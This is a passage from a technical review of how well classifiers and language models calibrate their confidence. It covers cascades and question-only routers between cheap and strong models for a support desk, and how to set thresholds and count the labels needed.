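| Qwen2.5 72B, token probability | None | 39.0 | 0.247 |
| Qwen2.5 72B, stated confidence | In the prompt | 62.8 | 0.098 |
| Qwen2.5 72B, token probability | In the prompt | 62.3 | 0.082 |

Without examples in the prompt, the language models' calibration error was 2.5 to more than 3 times BERT's. With examples, Llama's token probabilities were about as well calibrated as those of a BERT trained with ordinary log loss, without any change to Llama's weights. BERT's macro-F1 was still about four points higher.

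Focal loss gives less weight to training cases that the model already gets right with high confidence. This weakens the pressure towards a probability of 1, which probably explains the lower error. Giving more weight to rare topics, however, nearly doubled BERT's calibration error on the full test set, from 0.078 to 0.148. Alves and Vermeersch had the same problem when they weighted their classes.

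The results for the language models come from one run each of models released in 2024. *Error Detection for PET/CT Radiology Reports* (2026) supports the same conclusion with a different task. It reports an ECE of 0.027 to 0.033 for BERT models with at least six layers. Gemma and Llama also gave most reports a probability near 0 or 1, but those extreme scores were often wrong. The smallest BERT, with four layers, had an ECE of 0.165, so a small network isn't necessarily well calibrated.

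### Eighteen social science tasks

*Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) reports a broader comparison, but only its accuracy figures include a trained classifier. Ibrahim and Zaki preregistered their hypotheses and analysis and reused 18 tasks (7,977 items in total) from an earlier evaluation by Ziems and colleagues. The tasks include judging the political leaning of a news article and the empathy in a reply to someone seeking support. Three tasks served as a pilot, and the main results come from the other 15.

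They tested Jev, two small decision models and 19 language models, including several from the Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 families. All got instructions but no labelled examples. None of the language models' interfaces returned usable token probabilities, so the researchers prompted each one to give a confidence score from 0 to 100 with its answer.

The table shows macro-F1 for eight of the tasks, along with Jev's ECE. The values for RoBERTa-large, a bigger version of RoBERTa, are those that Ziems and colleagues published in 2023.

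| Task | RoBERTa-large, fine-tuned | Jev | Best of 19 language models | Jev's ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 71.6 | 26.9 | 31.4 | 0.538 |
| Emotion | 71.6 | 48.4 | 61.9 | 0.281 |
| Leaning of news articles | 85.1 | 65.4 | 82.6 | 0.125 |
| Figurative language | 99.2 | 86.3 | 92.5 | 0.039 |
| Misinformation | 81.6 | 79.6 | 83.9 | 0.108 |
| Changes in word meaning | 62.3 | 68.3 | 84.9 | 0.170 |
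| Persuasion in conversations | 33.3 | 56.1 | 75.0 | 0.185 |
| Features of Indian English | 3.0 | 64.0 | 59.8 | 0.063 |

RoBERTa-large beat the best language model on 9 of the 17 tasks for which it has a score. This is impressive for a model from 2019, especially since the researchers used the test results to pick the best of 19 language models for each task. RoBERTa-large also beat Jev on 11 of the 17 tasks. Jev trailed the best language model on 14 of the 15 main tasks, by a median of 11.6 points.

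RoBERTa seems to have lost on some tasks because its training failed. On persuasion in conversations, it scored 33.3, exactly what a model would score by giving every case the same label when two labels are equally common. On Indian English, it scored below random guessing (3.3). A developer would have noticed either failure on held-out data and tried again, or concluded that there were too few labeled examples.

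Ibrahim and Zaki didn't rerun RoBERTa-large, so their study has no calibration figure for it. The study shows that the classifier's answers were often more reliable than the language models', but it can't show whether the classifier's probabilities were too.

For the other models, the first hypothesis was that Jev would be better calibrated than every language model. Jev beat 16 of the 19 but lost to three Claude models. The table shows medians over the 15 main tasks. The last two columns cover answers with a confidence of at least 0.9.

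| Model | ECE, equal-width bins | ECE, equal-sized groups | Accuracy at 0.9 | Coverage at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.066 | 0.089 | 86% | 26% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.073 | 0.123 | 95% | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.075 | 0.156 | 94% | 10% |
| Jev | 0.157 | 0.154 | 82% | 38% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.189 | 0.202 | 80% | 74% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.333 | 0.331 | 64% | 86% |

Part of the Claude models' lead depends on how the scores are binned. Their stated scores cluster on a few round numbers, and when each bin holds the same number of scores, Sonnet 5 is only level with Jev. Jev's figures use its separate "confidence" value, but using the probability of its chosen option gives a similar median ECE of 0.168.

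The second hypothesis was that on the median task, answers with a Jev confidence of at least 0.9 would be at least 85% accurate and make up at least 15% of the cases. These answers covered enough cases but weren't accurate enough. On empathy, 78% of the answers had a confidence of at least 0.9, and only 38% of those were right. The third hypothesis, that Jev would be worse calibrated on Indian English than on similar tasks, also failed. Its ECE there was the lowest of all the models.

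This seems to be the social science study in Tang and Zheng's review, so its results and the review's shouldn't count as separate evidence.

Ibrahim and Zaki also built cascades that kept Jev's answer when its confidence reached a threshold and otherwise used a language model's.

| Second model | Threshold | Accuracy, second model alone | Accuracy, cascade | Cost relative to second model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
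| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.8 | 67.8% | 67.4% | 56% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.5 | 62.2% | 63.9% | 27% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.5 | 62.6% | 63.8% | 84% |

Two of the cascades were more accurate than the second model alone because Jev and the language model made different mistakes. The cascade with Gemma could save little money because Gemma costs only about twice as much as Jev. At a threshold of 0.8, it cost 13% more than sending everything to Gemma.

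### Labels, base rates or architecture?

A trained classifier differs from a prompted language model in at least three ways: it has seen labels for the task, it has learned how common each class is, and it has a different architecture. The evidence is strongest for the labels. Henning and colleagues kept the language models fixed and added labelled examples to the prompt. This removed about 98% of the calibration gap between Qwen's token probabilities and those of a BERT trained with log loss, and 99% of the gap for Llama. Some of that gain may come from learning the names of the topics, since the researchers discarded any topic that wasn't on the official list.

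The empathy test set had 166 replies at each of three levels, but Jev put 422 of the 498 in the lowest level. Gemini 3.8 Flash made the same mistake. The human coders evidently distinguished the levels in ways that the written definitions didn't convey, and RoBERTa-large learned those distinctions from labeled examples. Support desks have similar conventions, such as sending error codes to billing whenever the payment has already left the account.

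A trained classifier learns base rates, among other things, from its labels, but an operator can correct for base rates without training one. Zhuang and colleagues showed that fitting a shift and a scale factor on labelled cases halved Jev's ECE for search relevance. Sometimes labels from other tasks are enough. Ibrahim and Zaki fitted one temperature per model on the three pilot tasks, and Llama 4 Scout's median ECE on the main tasks fell from 0.312 to 0.060. Neither correction changes how a score ranks the answers, so neither would have fixed Jev's scores on empathy.

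There is little evidence that the architecture itself helps. Several of the open decision models that Ibrahim and Zaki tested are related to BERT but were not trained on these tasks. One, Laya, had a median ECE of 0.275, and another, which uses an older classifier, had 0.204. Both are worse than Jev's, though this may be partly because the systems define confidence differently.

A classifier has one structural advantage because it gives exactly one probability per class. For a language model, the operator has to choose how to turn token probabilities into label probabilities. *When Calibration Depends on the Scoring Rule* (2026) compared a biomedical language model with an instruction-tuned one and found that averaging the log-probabilities of a label's tokens, instead of adding them, reversed which model was better calibrated in all six matched comparisons, while accuracy hardly changed.

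### What each option costs

| | Trained classifier | Language model or decision model |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | Needed for every class before launch | Needed only to check or correct the scores |
| Training | Hours to days on a few processors | None |
| Price per 1,000 cases | The cost of running a server | $0.027 for Jev, $0.04 to $7.90 for the 19 language models |
| Time per case | About 0.003 seconds | 0.09 to 0.27 seconds for Jev, about a second for GPT-6 Luna |
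| Adding a class | Label examples and retrain | Edit the request and retest |

Henning and colleagues report that a news classifier about the size of BERT took 2.5 hours to train on four high-end Nvidia processors and then needed about 3 milliseconds per article. On the same hardware, the 70-billion-parameter models took about 5 seconds per article without examples in the prompt and 30 seconds with them, up to 10,000 times as long. Most operators would see a smaller difference, because commercial services run large models much more efficiently. A delay of even a full second also hardly matters for a support desk.

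Labels are the largest cost, unless the desk already has them in its records. At $1 each, 5,000 labels cost $5,000. At the prices in Ibrahim and Zaki's study, a desk with 1,000 messages a day would pay about $10 a year for Jev or $2,900 for Claude Fable 5.1, so savings on fees wouldn't cover the labels within a year, but better accuracy might. If the desk acts on every answer and each error costs $5, a classifier that gets 2 more messages in 100 right saves $100 a day, which covers the labels in 50 days.

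Rare classes take more work to label, because the operator has to read many messages to find a few examples. Henning and colleagues also tested classifiers on hospital notes with 8,930 possible medical codes, most of which had fewer than 100 training examples. The best classifier had a macro-F1 of only 20. Its calibration error was 0.083 for codes with at least 1,000 examples and 0.138 for codes with 100 to 999. The error was only 0.046 for the rarest codes, but a classifier can easily have a low error on a rare code by never assigning it.

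Adding a class to a trained classifier can also be awkward. If the company opens a fraud team, the desk can add "fraud" to a language model's options the same day. The classifier's probabilities still add up to 1 over the four old teams, so it may send a fraud report to billing with a score of 0.97. To fix this, the desk needs examples of fraud reports and has to relabel old messages that went to billing but would now go to fraud.

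### When to choose which

A trained classifier is the better choice when the desk has plenty of labeled messages for every team, the categories rarely change, and new messages look like old ones. Its advantage should be greatest where the right answer depends on local conventions. It also suits very high message volumes and data that can't leave the company, though an open-weight language model can run in-house too.

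A language model or decision model is better when labels are scarce, categories change often, or the task requires knowledge that a classifier can't learn from a few thousand examples. On changes in word meaning, for instance, the best language model beat RoBERTa-large by more than 22 points. A few hundred labels are too few to train a good classifier for many classes, but an operator can use them to correct the language model's scores or as examples in the prompt.

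The evidence favoring trained classifiers is stronger for accuracy than for calibration. Henning and colleagues measured both on the same articles, but used older language models. Ibrahim and Zaki tested recent models but didn't measure a trained classifier's calibration. Neither study shows whether a fine-tuned BERT is better calibrated than Jev or a current Claude model on the same cases. A desk that already has labeled messages can find out by holding back a few hundred and comparing the models' scores on them.

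A desk without labels can start with a language model and later train a classifier on the cases that people have reviewed. However, the router sends people mainly the uncertain messages, so a classifier trained only on those cases would have few ordinary messages to learn from and would learn the wrong base rates. The desk can avoid this by also sending reviewers a random 5% of the messages classified with high confidence and counting each of them 20 times in training, which restores the original mix.

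## Does confidence-based routing between models save money without losing accuracy?

Confidence-based routing usually saves money but often loses a little accuracy. Whether it is worthwhile depends mostly on how much harm an error does compared with the price of a call to the stronger model.

*Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (Moslem and Kelleher, 2026) distinguishes two designs. A cascade runs the cheap model first, scores its answer, and passes the case to a stronger model if the score is too low. A question-only router picks one model before any model answers. The cascade has more information because it can use the cheap model's answer, but every escalated case incurs the cost of both models.

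### The sums

If the cheap model costs c per case, the strong one costs s, and the cascade escalates a share e of the cases, the mean cost is c + e × s. With costs of 1 and 20 and 30% of cases escalated, that is 1 + 0.3 × 20 = 7, or 65% less than sending every case to the strong model. A question-only router that sent the same share to the strong model would cost 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 20 = 6.7, so running the cheap model on the escalated cases as well adds little at these prices.

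A cascade is cheaper than the strong model alone only if e, the share of queries it escalates, is below 1 − c/s, where c and s are the cheap and strong models' costs per query. That limit is 95% here, but it falls as the prices get closer, reaching 50% if the strong model costs twice as much as the cheap one. This is how Ibrahim and Zaki's cascade of Jev and Gemma could cost more than Gemma alone.

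Kotte reports a 31% saving from a cascade of two models, with 4 and 12 billion parameters, that extracted camera settings from photo searches. The larger model cost 3.02 times as much as the smaller one. When a search is escalated, Kotte's formula counts only the larger model's cost, but the smaller model has to run first to produce the confidence score. The reported mean cost of 2.08 times the smaller model's cost implies that the cascade escalated about 53% of searches. Counting both runs raises the mean to about 2.6 and cuts the saving to 13%. The cascade also had a lower F1 score than the larger model, at 0.91 compared with 0.932.

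To see what happens to accuracy, suppose the cheap model picks the right team for 80% of the support desk's messages and the strong model for 92%. If the desk escalates a random 30%, accuracy is

0.7 × 0.80 + 0.3 × 0.92 = 83.6%

A useful score keeps the easier messages with the cheap model, so suppose 90% of the accepted answers are right. The escalated messages are then harder than average, and the strong model might get only 85% of them right:

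0.7 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.85 = 88.5%

| Policy | Right answers per 1,000 | Mean cost |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap model only | 800 | 1 |
| Cascade, random 30% escalated | 836 | 7 |
| Cascade, lowest-scoring 30% escalated | 885 | 7 |
| Cascade with a perfect score, 20% escalated | At least 920 | 5 |
| Strong model only | 920 | 20 |

With a perfect confidence score, the router would accept the cheap model's 800 right answers and escalate the 200 wrong ones. The strong model is right on 920 messages, and the cheap model is right on at most 800 of those, so the strong model would correct at least 120 of the 200 errors. Routing would then get at least 920 messages right, as many as the strong model alone. A good enough score can save money without losing accuracy, and can even make routing more accurate than either model alone. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) gives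 the example of two models that are each right half the time. If a perfect checker escalates only the first model's errors and the second model fixes half of them, accuracy is 75%.

With the more realistic score, the cascade makes 35 more errors per 1,000 messages than the strong model alone. If the models cost $0.001 and $0.02 per message, the cascade saves $13 in fees, so it pays off only if an error costs less than about $0.37. At $5 per error, the extra errors cost $175. A support desk with errors that expensive should probably send every message to the strong model, unless speed matters a lot.

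### Ranking for a budget, calibration for a cost rule

To escalate 30% of its messages, a desk sets the threshold just above the lowest 30% of scores. As with any coverage target, only the ranking of the scores determines which messages are escalated, so the 88.5% figure doesn't depend on calibration.

Calibration matters when a fixed cost rule sets the threshold. Let C be the cost of a call to the strong model, E the cost of an error, and p₁ and p₂ the two models' chances of being right. Escalating is worthwhile when (p₂ − p₁) × E > C, or

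p₁ < p₂ − C/E

If C is $0.02, E is $0.10 and p₂ is always 0.92, the threshold is 0.72. Suppose the cheap model gives some messages a score of 0.85 but is right on only 60% of them. The desk would keep those messages because 0.85 is above the threshold, although escalating each one would save an average of (0.92 − 0.60) × $0.10 − $0.02 = $0.012.

Recalibration cut the expected calibration error (ECE) of Kotte's cascade from 0.12 to 0.03. But Kotte recalibrated with an increasing function, which keeps the scores in the same order, and chose the threshold on labelled searches to reach a target F1. A threshold chosen the same way on the raw scores would have escalated the same searches, apart from ties. The result therefore doesn't support Kotte's argument that engineering effort should go into calibration rather than threshold tuning.

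Self-REF trains a model to add a "confident" or "unconfident" token to its answer. Chuang and colleagues measured how many questions an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 had to pass to the 70-billion-parameter version for the pair to match the larger model's accuracy. The next-best method after Self-REF used the answer's token probability in an ordinary fine-tuned model.

| Question set | Escalated, Self-REF | Escalated, fine-tuned token probability |
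|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 39% | 90% |
| Elementary science | 49% | 70% |
| School maths | 65% | 70% |
| Medical exams | 40% | 80% |

On the medical questions, token probabilities had a lower ECE than Self-REF (0.059 compared with 0.066), yet the cascade that used them had to escalate twice as many questions. Part of Self-REF's success comes from training the small model on each task while leaving the large one unchanged, which makes it easier to match the large model's accuracy, but the competing method had the same advantage. When the researchers trained Self-REF on the science questions and tested it on general knowledge, the share of questions it had to escalate rose from 39% to 70%.

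### When the strong model would fail too

A cheap model's low confidence is a reason to escalate a case only if the strong model is likely to do better. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023) prove in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* that the best rule escalates when p₂ − p₁ exceeds the cost of the call divided by the cost of an error, where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the cheap and strong models are correct on that case. If p₂ is the same for every case, this rule reduces to the ordinary cascade, which escalates when p₁ falls below a threshold. The ordinary cascade is also optimal whenever ranking cases by p₁ gives the same order as ranking them by p₁ − p₂.

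Suppose the support desk can afford to escalate 100 of 200 messages. In the first hundred, customers have left out a detail needed to answer the question, so the cheap model gets 60% right and the strong model 62%. In the other hundred, the messages include the needed details but the problems are complicated, and the models get 75% and 95% right. A confidence threshold escalates the first hundred, on which the cheap model is less confident, and gains 2 right answers, while escalating the second hundred would have gained 20.

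Jitkrittum and colleagues identify three situations in which confidence is unreliable for routing: the strong model is a specialist, some labels are wrong, or the data have changed since training. For the first, they paired a general image classifier with a larger one trained mostly on pictures of dogs. The confidence-based cascade sent many other images to the larger model unnecessarily. A small network did better, using only the first model's probabilities and trained to predict the difference between the two models' correctness. When the specialist was trained on more non-dog images, the network overfitted and lost its advantage on new images.

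Their experiments used only images. Bouchard (2026), in *Is Escalation Worth It?*, extends the argument to language models with a formula for how much a score improves on random escalation, averaged over every possible escalation rate:

gain = a₁(1 − a₁)(AUROC₁ − 0.5) − a₂(1 − a₂)(AUROC₂ − 0.5)

Here a₁ and a₂ are the accuracies of the cheap and strong models. AUROC₁ measures how well the score separates the cheap model's right and wrong answers, and AUROC₂ measures how well the same score predicts whether the strong model will be right. With accuracies of 80% and 92% and an AUROC₁ of 0.80, the first term is 0.16 × 0.30, or 4.8 points. If the score does not predict whether the strong model will be right, the cascade gains all 4.8 points. If AUROC₂ is also 0.80, the second term subtracts 2.2 points, and the gain falls to 2.6.

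A high AUROC therefore does not ensure that routing beats random escalation, because the scores may mainly identify questions that are hard for every model. Bouchard simulated scores that all had an AUROC of 0.90 for the first model but depended to varying degrees on how hard the questions were for models in general. On a set of short factual questions, the gain over random escalation fell from 3.2 points to −1.8 as that dependence increased.

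Bouchard also built real cascades from a pool of eight models, using nine scores and five benchmarks. Two-model cascades were 2.1 to 8.2 points more accurate than the best single model that fitted the same budget. Some of that gain comes from spending the whole budget. In the support desk example, a budget of 7 is too small to use the strong model for every message, but escalating messages at random still beats the cheap model by 3.6 points. Allowing three or more models did not help in 118 of 135 comparisons and never added more than 0.43 points on average.

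### Three cascades for marking student work

The most practical test of stated confidence in a cascade comes from Khan Academy, an online education provider. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (Burleigh, 2026) used 2,100 decisions about whether a school student's explanation of a maths problem met a marking criterion. Three experts had marked each one. A small model gave its decision and a confidence from 0 to 100, and low-confidence cases went to a larger model from the same developer.

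Burleigh measured agreement with the experts' majority by Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. For each pair of models, Burleigh looked for the cheapest threshold that kept kappa within 0.02 of the larger model's. Costs are per 1,000 decisions, and those for the cascades are calculated from the share of decisions escalated to the larger model.

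| Pair | AUROC, small model | Escalated | Kappa: small, cascade, large | Cost: small, cascade, large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 | 0.857 | 7% | 0.783, 0.802, 0.819 | $1.64, $2.27, $9.49 |
| GPT-5.4 nano and GPT-5.4 | 0.757 | 47% | 0.677, 0.763, 0.770 | $0.30, $3.54, $6.88 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Pro | 0.678 | 13% | 0.740, 0.783, 0.810 | $0.39, $1.09, $5.59 |

The Claude cascade cost 76% less than Opus alone. Its loss of 0.017 in kappa was within the margin of error, but the data were also compatible with a loss of up to 0.039. The median response time fell from 5.3 to 2.1 seconds. Only the Gemini cascade had a statistically clear loss. Flash-Lite gave only three confidence values, all close to 100, so no threshold met the 0.02 target.

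Burleigh concludes that whether a cascade works depends on the quality of the small model's confidence, but the costs complicate this conclusion. The GPT cascade agreed with the experts slightly less than Haiku did alone, and cost more than twice as much. The Gemini cascade, which was considered a failure, matched Haiku's kappa and cost a third less. These kappas have margins of error of about 0.03, but they show why an operator should compare a cascade with every available model used alone, not only with the larger model in the same family.

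GPT-5.4 nano probably had a 47% escalation rate because it had the widest gap to close and ranked its answers less well than Haiku did. Burleigh attributes the rate to nano understating its confidence, but that can't be the cause, because the threshold came from labelled decisions and would have moved with the scores.

Opus did much worse on the 139 decisions that Haiku escalated, with a kappa of 0.471 compared with 0.819 overall, though this was still much better than Haiku's own 0.211. Haiku was also less confident where the experts disagreed, with an average confidence of 0.83 where they split and 0.91 where all three agreed. When experts disagree, there may be no clear right answer for a stronger model to find, which is close to Jitkrittum and colleagues' case of wrong labels. In Kotte's photo searches, however, the larger model did almost as well on the escalated searches as on all of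 them, with F1 scores of 0.928 and 0.932.

### Is a trained predictor worth the labels?

A correctness predictor can supply the score for a cascade, but studies disagree about whether it beats signals that need no training.

*Confident or Seek Stronger* (Chuang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison, and its lead researcher also led Self-REF. It covered eight confidence signals, eight small models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, two larger models and 14 datasets, for more than 1,500 settings. Three signals consistently performed best. Two were probes of the small model's hidden states, one trained on the dataset being tested and the other on the remaining 13. The third was perplexity, which is based on the average log-probability of the answer's tokens and needs no training. Stated confidence did poorly, unlike Haiku's in Burleigh's test, probably because these models were much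 weaker than Haiku.

The distribution of confidence scores depended on the small model and the confidence signal, but hardly at all on the dataset. A threshold chosen on other datasets therefore escalated about the intended share of a new dataset's questions to the larger model. This lets an operator predict the cost before labelling any data, but not the accuracy, because a score with the same distribution on an easy dataset and a hard one can't be calibrated on both.

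In *Zero-Shot Confidence Estimation for Small LLMs*, Nguyen (2026) is more sceptical about training. For each of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, Nguyen trained a predictor on embeddings of 1,000 labelled exam questions. An embedding is a list of numbers that summarises a text. On new exam questions, the predictors had an AUROC of 0.644 to 0.676, compared with 0.650 to 0.714 for the average log-probability of the model's answer. On trivia, the AUROC of the predictors fell to between 0.512 and 0.564, close to chance, while that of log-probability rose to between 0.717 and 0.833.

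Nguyen says that the predictor never exceeds the untrained signal. For Llama, the predictor scored slightly higher, at 0.662 to 0.650, but the difference is within the margin of error. The 1,000 labels therefore produced no measurable improvement.

Even log-probability, the better signal, improved routing only modestly. On the exam questions, the small models averaged 35.8% accuracy and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 78.7%. Escalating the 40% of answers with the lowest log-probability gave 55.8%, while escalating the same share at random would have given about 53.0%. When the cheap model is wrong on most questions, most of them need escalation, so routing can save little money without losing accuracy.

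Differences in what the predictors take as input and what they learn to predict explain much of the disagreement. Nguyen's predictor used only the question, so it could learn which kinds of question are hard but not whether a particular answer was wrong. Its training data also came from a single exam. The successful probes used the model's internal state, and the one that worked on unfamiliar data was trained on 13 datasets. Self-REF's score depends on both the question and the answer.

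Bouchard's experiment isolates the effect of what a predictor is trained to predict. Two of the predictors had the same input, an embedding of the question and the answer together, but one learned to predict whether the current model was right and the other how much the next model would improve on it. The table shows the gain in accuracy over the best affordable single model, in percentage points. The token score measures how concentrated the token probabilities are.

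| Benchmark | Token score, no training | Trained on correctness | Trained on benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 3.93 | 2.33 | 2.30 |
| Trivia | 5.72 | 5.27 | 7.20 |
| Maths | 2.80 | 2.13 | 3.46 |
| Short factual questions | 8.22 | 6.18 | 7.60 |
| Coding | 7.01 | 4.65 | 7.32 |

The predictor trained on correctness did worse than the token score on all five benchmarks. Training it to predict the benefit of escalation instead put it ahead on three of them, as Jitkrittum and colleagues' theory suggests it could. This training requires both the strong model's and the cheap model's answers to every training question, and the resulting predictor overfits easily. Allowing a third model lowered the benefit-trained cascade's accuracy by 2.2 points on the short factual questions.

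Token probability is the sensible starting point for most operators. If a few hundred labelled cases are available, it is better to use them to learn where the strong model helps than where the cheap model fails.

### Routers that use no confidence

Question-only routers avoid running the cheap model on questions it can't handle. RouteLLM, one of the best known, estimates from the question how likely people are to prefer the strong model's answer. Moslem and Kelleher explain that it learns this partly from votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' replies. Simpler routers look up similar past questions and choose the model that did best on them.

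The performance of these routers has levelled off. *The Routing Plateau* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 of them on five benchmarks. The five best methods were on average 0.22 points apart, and looking up similar questions ranked second. Even the best setups scored 10.6 to 29.4 points below an oracle that always picks a model with the right answer if there is one. Ten times more training data, larger text encoders and fuller training together added 1.24 points on average.

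Lu and colleagues argue that the routers mostly learn which models are good overall, not which one will get a particular question right. On their own benchmark, questions that at most three of the nine models answered correctly made up 14% of the total but accounted for 65% of the gap between the routers and the oracle. With nine models, one will often guess right by luck, which could inflate the oracle's accuracy. To check, the researchers counted a model as right only if most of its ten attempts were correct, and the oracle's accuracy fell only from 82.7% to 81.7%.

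Other comparisons found similar results. *LLMRouterBench* (2026) tested ten methods on 21 datasets and found that several, including commercial routers, did not reliably beat a simple baseline. According to *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026), the best router on that benchmark averaged 71.9%, the best single model 68.0% and the oracle 91.6%. *LLM Router* (2026) tested more than 1,300 configurations of routers that read only the question and found that more elaborate designs gave no improvement distinguishable from noise.

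Confidence can help train a router that sees only the question. In *Leveraging Uncertainty Estimation for Efficient LLM Routing*, Zhang, Mehradfar and colleagues (2025) trained routers to prefer whichever of two models had the lower semantic entropy on similar questions. On a set of open-ended conversations, the best of these routers had to send 56% of requests to the strong model to close 80% of the performance gap between the models. The better of two RouteLLM versions had to send 78%, no better than random choice. The benefit was much smaller on school maths, where the new router had to send 75%, compared with 80% for random choice. Both models, GPT-4 and Mixtral, are now long out of date.

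A probe is a compromise between the two designs, because it can read the cheap model's hidden state after the question and stop the model before it writes an answer. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) used such a probe to choose between a 7-billion-parameter maths model and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. The pair matched the stronger model's accuracy of 91.2% at 17% lower cost.

The choice between a cascade and a question-only router may depend on speed. Nguyen's question-only predictor took under a millisecond, while the log-probability score took 1.5 to 4.8 seconds because the small model had to finish its answer first. For a support desk that needs only a one-word label, a cascade can use the extra information from the small model's answer with almost no delay.

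## How is a threshold set, and how many labels does it take?

An operator needs labelled cases from its own traffic to set a threshold, because scores calibrated on one company's data may not be calibrated on another's, as Molas argued. Fifty labels can be enough to correct the scale of the scores. Showing that the error rate above the threshold stays below 5% usually takes several hundred labels, and showing that it stays below 1% can take more than a thousand.

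### The procedure

The support desk could proceed as follows:

1. Draw a random sample from live traffic, say 1,000 messages from the past month. Messages that someone has already escalated won't do, because they are harder than average.
2. Have people who can't see the model's answers decide which team should handle each message.
3. Split the sample at random into parts of 200, 400 and 400, keeping all messages from one customer in the same part.
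4. Recalibrate the scores on the 200.
5. Choose the threshold on one set of 400, for example the lowest one at which 95% of the accepted answers are right.
6. Apply that threshold to the other 400, and record the coverage and the number of errors among the accepted answers.

Step 6 needs fresh messages because step 5 tends to select thresholds that did well partly by chance. If the desk tries fifty thresholds and keeps one that just reaches 95%, chance probably contributed to that result, and the threshold's error rate will tend to be higher on new messages.

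An operator who computes the threshold from the cost of errors and reviews can skip step 5. An operator who only wants a certain error rate needs only the ranking, and can skip step 4.

### Three ways to recalibrate

Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same number T:

p(option k) = exp(zₖ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

The operator picks the T that gives the lowest log loss on the labelled messages. A T above 1 makes the scores less extreme, and a T below 1 does the opposite. If the interface returns only probabilities, the operator can use their logarithms as the logits.

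Platt scaling, which Zhuang and colleagues used on Jev's relevance scores, multiplies the log-odds of a score by a and adds b. For a yes/no question, temperature scaling is the special case where a = 1/T and b = 0. Without the shift b, temperature scaling can't correct scores that are all too high, as happens when they reflect the wrong base rate.

Isotonic regression doesn't assume any particular curve. It looks for the function m that never falls as the score rises and that minimises

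Σᵢ (m(pᵢ) − yᵢ)²

where yᵢ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose the desk has ten messages at each of four scores, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and the model got 60%, 50%, 70% and 90% of them right. The rates for 0.6 and 0.7 are in the wrong order, so isotonic regression pools them, and the new scores are 0.55, 0.55, 0.70 and 0.90. This flexibility takes more data, since each step of the function depends only on the labels near it. In tests by Dhar and colleagues with 5 to 15 labelled examples per prompt, isotonic regression left an average ECE of 0.111, compared with 0.181 for the raw scores and 0.054 for their own method, described below.

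Fitting a temperature takes very few labels. Islam (2026), in *Jev calibration, tested on 1,232 banking support messages*, had Jev classify customer messages from a public dataset with 77 intents. Jev was right 79.5% of the time, with an average confidence of 88.1%. Answers with a confidence of 1.0 were right 97.5% of the time, but those between 0.6 and 0.7 were right only 44% of the time. A single temperature fitted on 50 labels cut the median ECE on the remaining messages from 0.092 to 0.059, and one fitted on 400 labels cut it to 0.058.

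The extra 350 labels hardly helped because 50 were enough to estimate a single number, the temperature. The remaining calibration error is partly noise in the ECE and perhaps partly a pattern that no temperature can fix. The consultancy Verne ran this small test on one model and one dataset, so 50 labels may not be enough elsewhere.

### What recalibration can't repair

Correcting the scores with an increasing function keeps them in the same order, so it can't reduce what *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) calls ranking error.

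It also can't create new thresholds by splitting tied scores. Isotonic regression can even remove thresholds, as it did in the example by merging 0.6 and 0.7. *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (2026) shows the effect of ties on maths problems. Models trained with RLCR, which rewards both correctness and calibrated stated confidence, met their accuracy targets, but their actual accuracy moved in steps because they output so few distinct confidence values.

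For 6.2% of Islam's banking messages, Jev gave the correct intent a probability of exactly 0. Temperature scaling leaves that probability at 0, so neither a new threshold nor a fallback to Jev's second choice would recover the correct intent for those messages.

The rule about order has one small exception, which is that temperature scaling can change which of two messages has the higher top score when there are more than two options. Suppose message A has probabilities of 0.70 and 0.30 for two of four teams and 0 for the others, while message B has 0.75 for one team and about 0.083 for each of the other three. A temperature of 2 lowers A's top score to 0.60 and B's to 0.50, so A moves ahead. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) notes that such reordering is possible but rare.

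Ranking messages better requires more information than the score. If a 0.90 for billing is right 95% of the time and a 0.90 for technical only 80% of the time, a separate correction for each team would rank the billing messages higher. But more flexible corrections can also make the ranking worse. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* cites a 2024 study in which two methods that fit separate numbers for each class consistently lowered AUROC.

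### How many labels the test needs

Suppose the desk checks n accepted answers and finds no errors. If the true error rate is r, the chance of this result is (1 − r)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of r at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05, so r ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

Even if 100 accepted answers contain no errors, the true error rate could be about 3%. The table shows how many accepted answers the desk needs to put the upper bound on that rate at or below its limit.

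| Errors found | Accepted answers needed, 5% limit | Accepted answers needed, 1% limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 |
| 3 | 153 | 773 |
| 5 | 208 | 1,049 |

These figures include only accepted answers. If the desk accepts 60% of its messages, it needs a random sample of about 100 messages to get 59 accepted ones.

Planning for zero errors is risky because even a good system makes some. A system with a true error rate of 3% meets the 5% limit, but it has only a 17% chance of passing a test that allows no errors in 59 answers. With 400 accepted answers, the test would allow up to 12 errors, and the same system would pass a little over half the time. The closer the true rate is to the limit, the more labels it takes to tell them apart.

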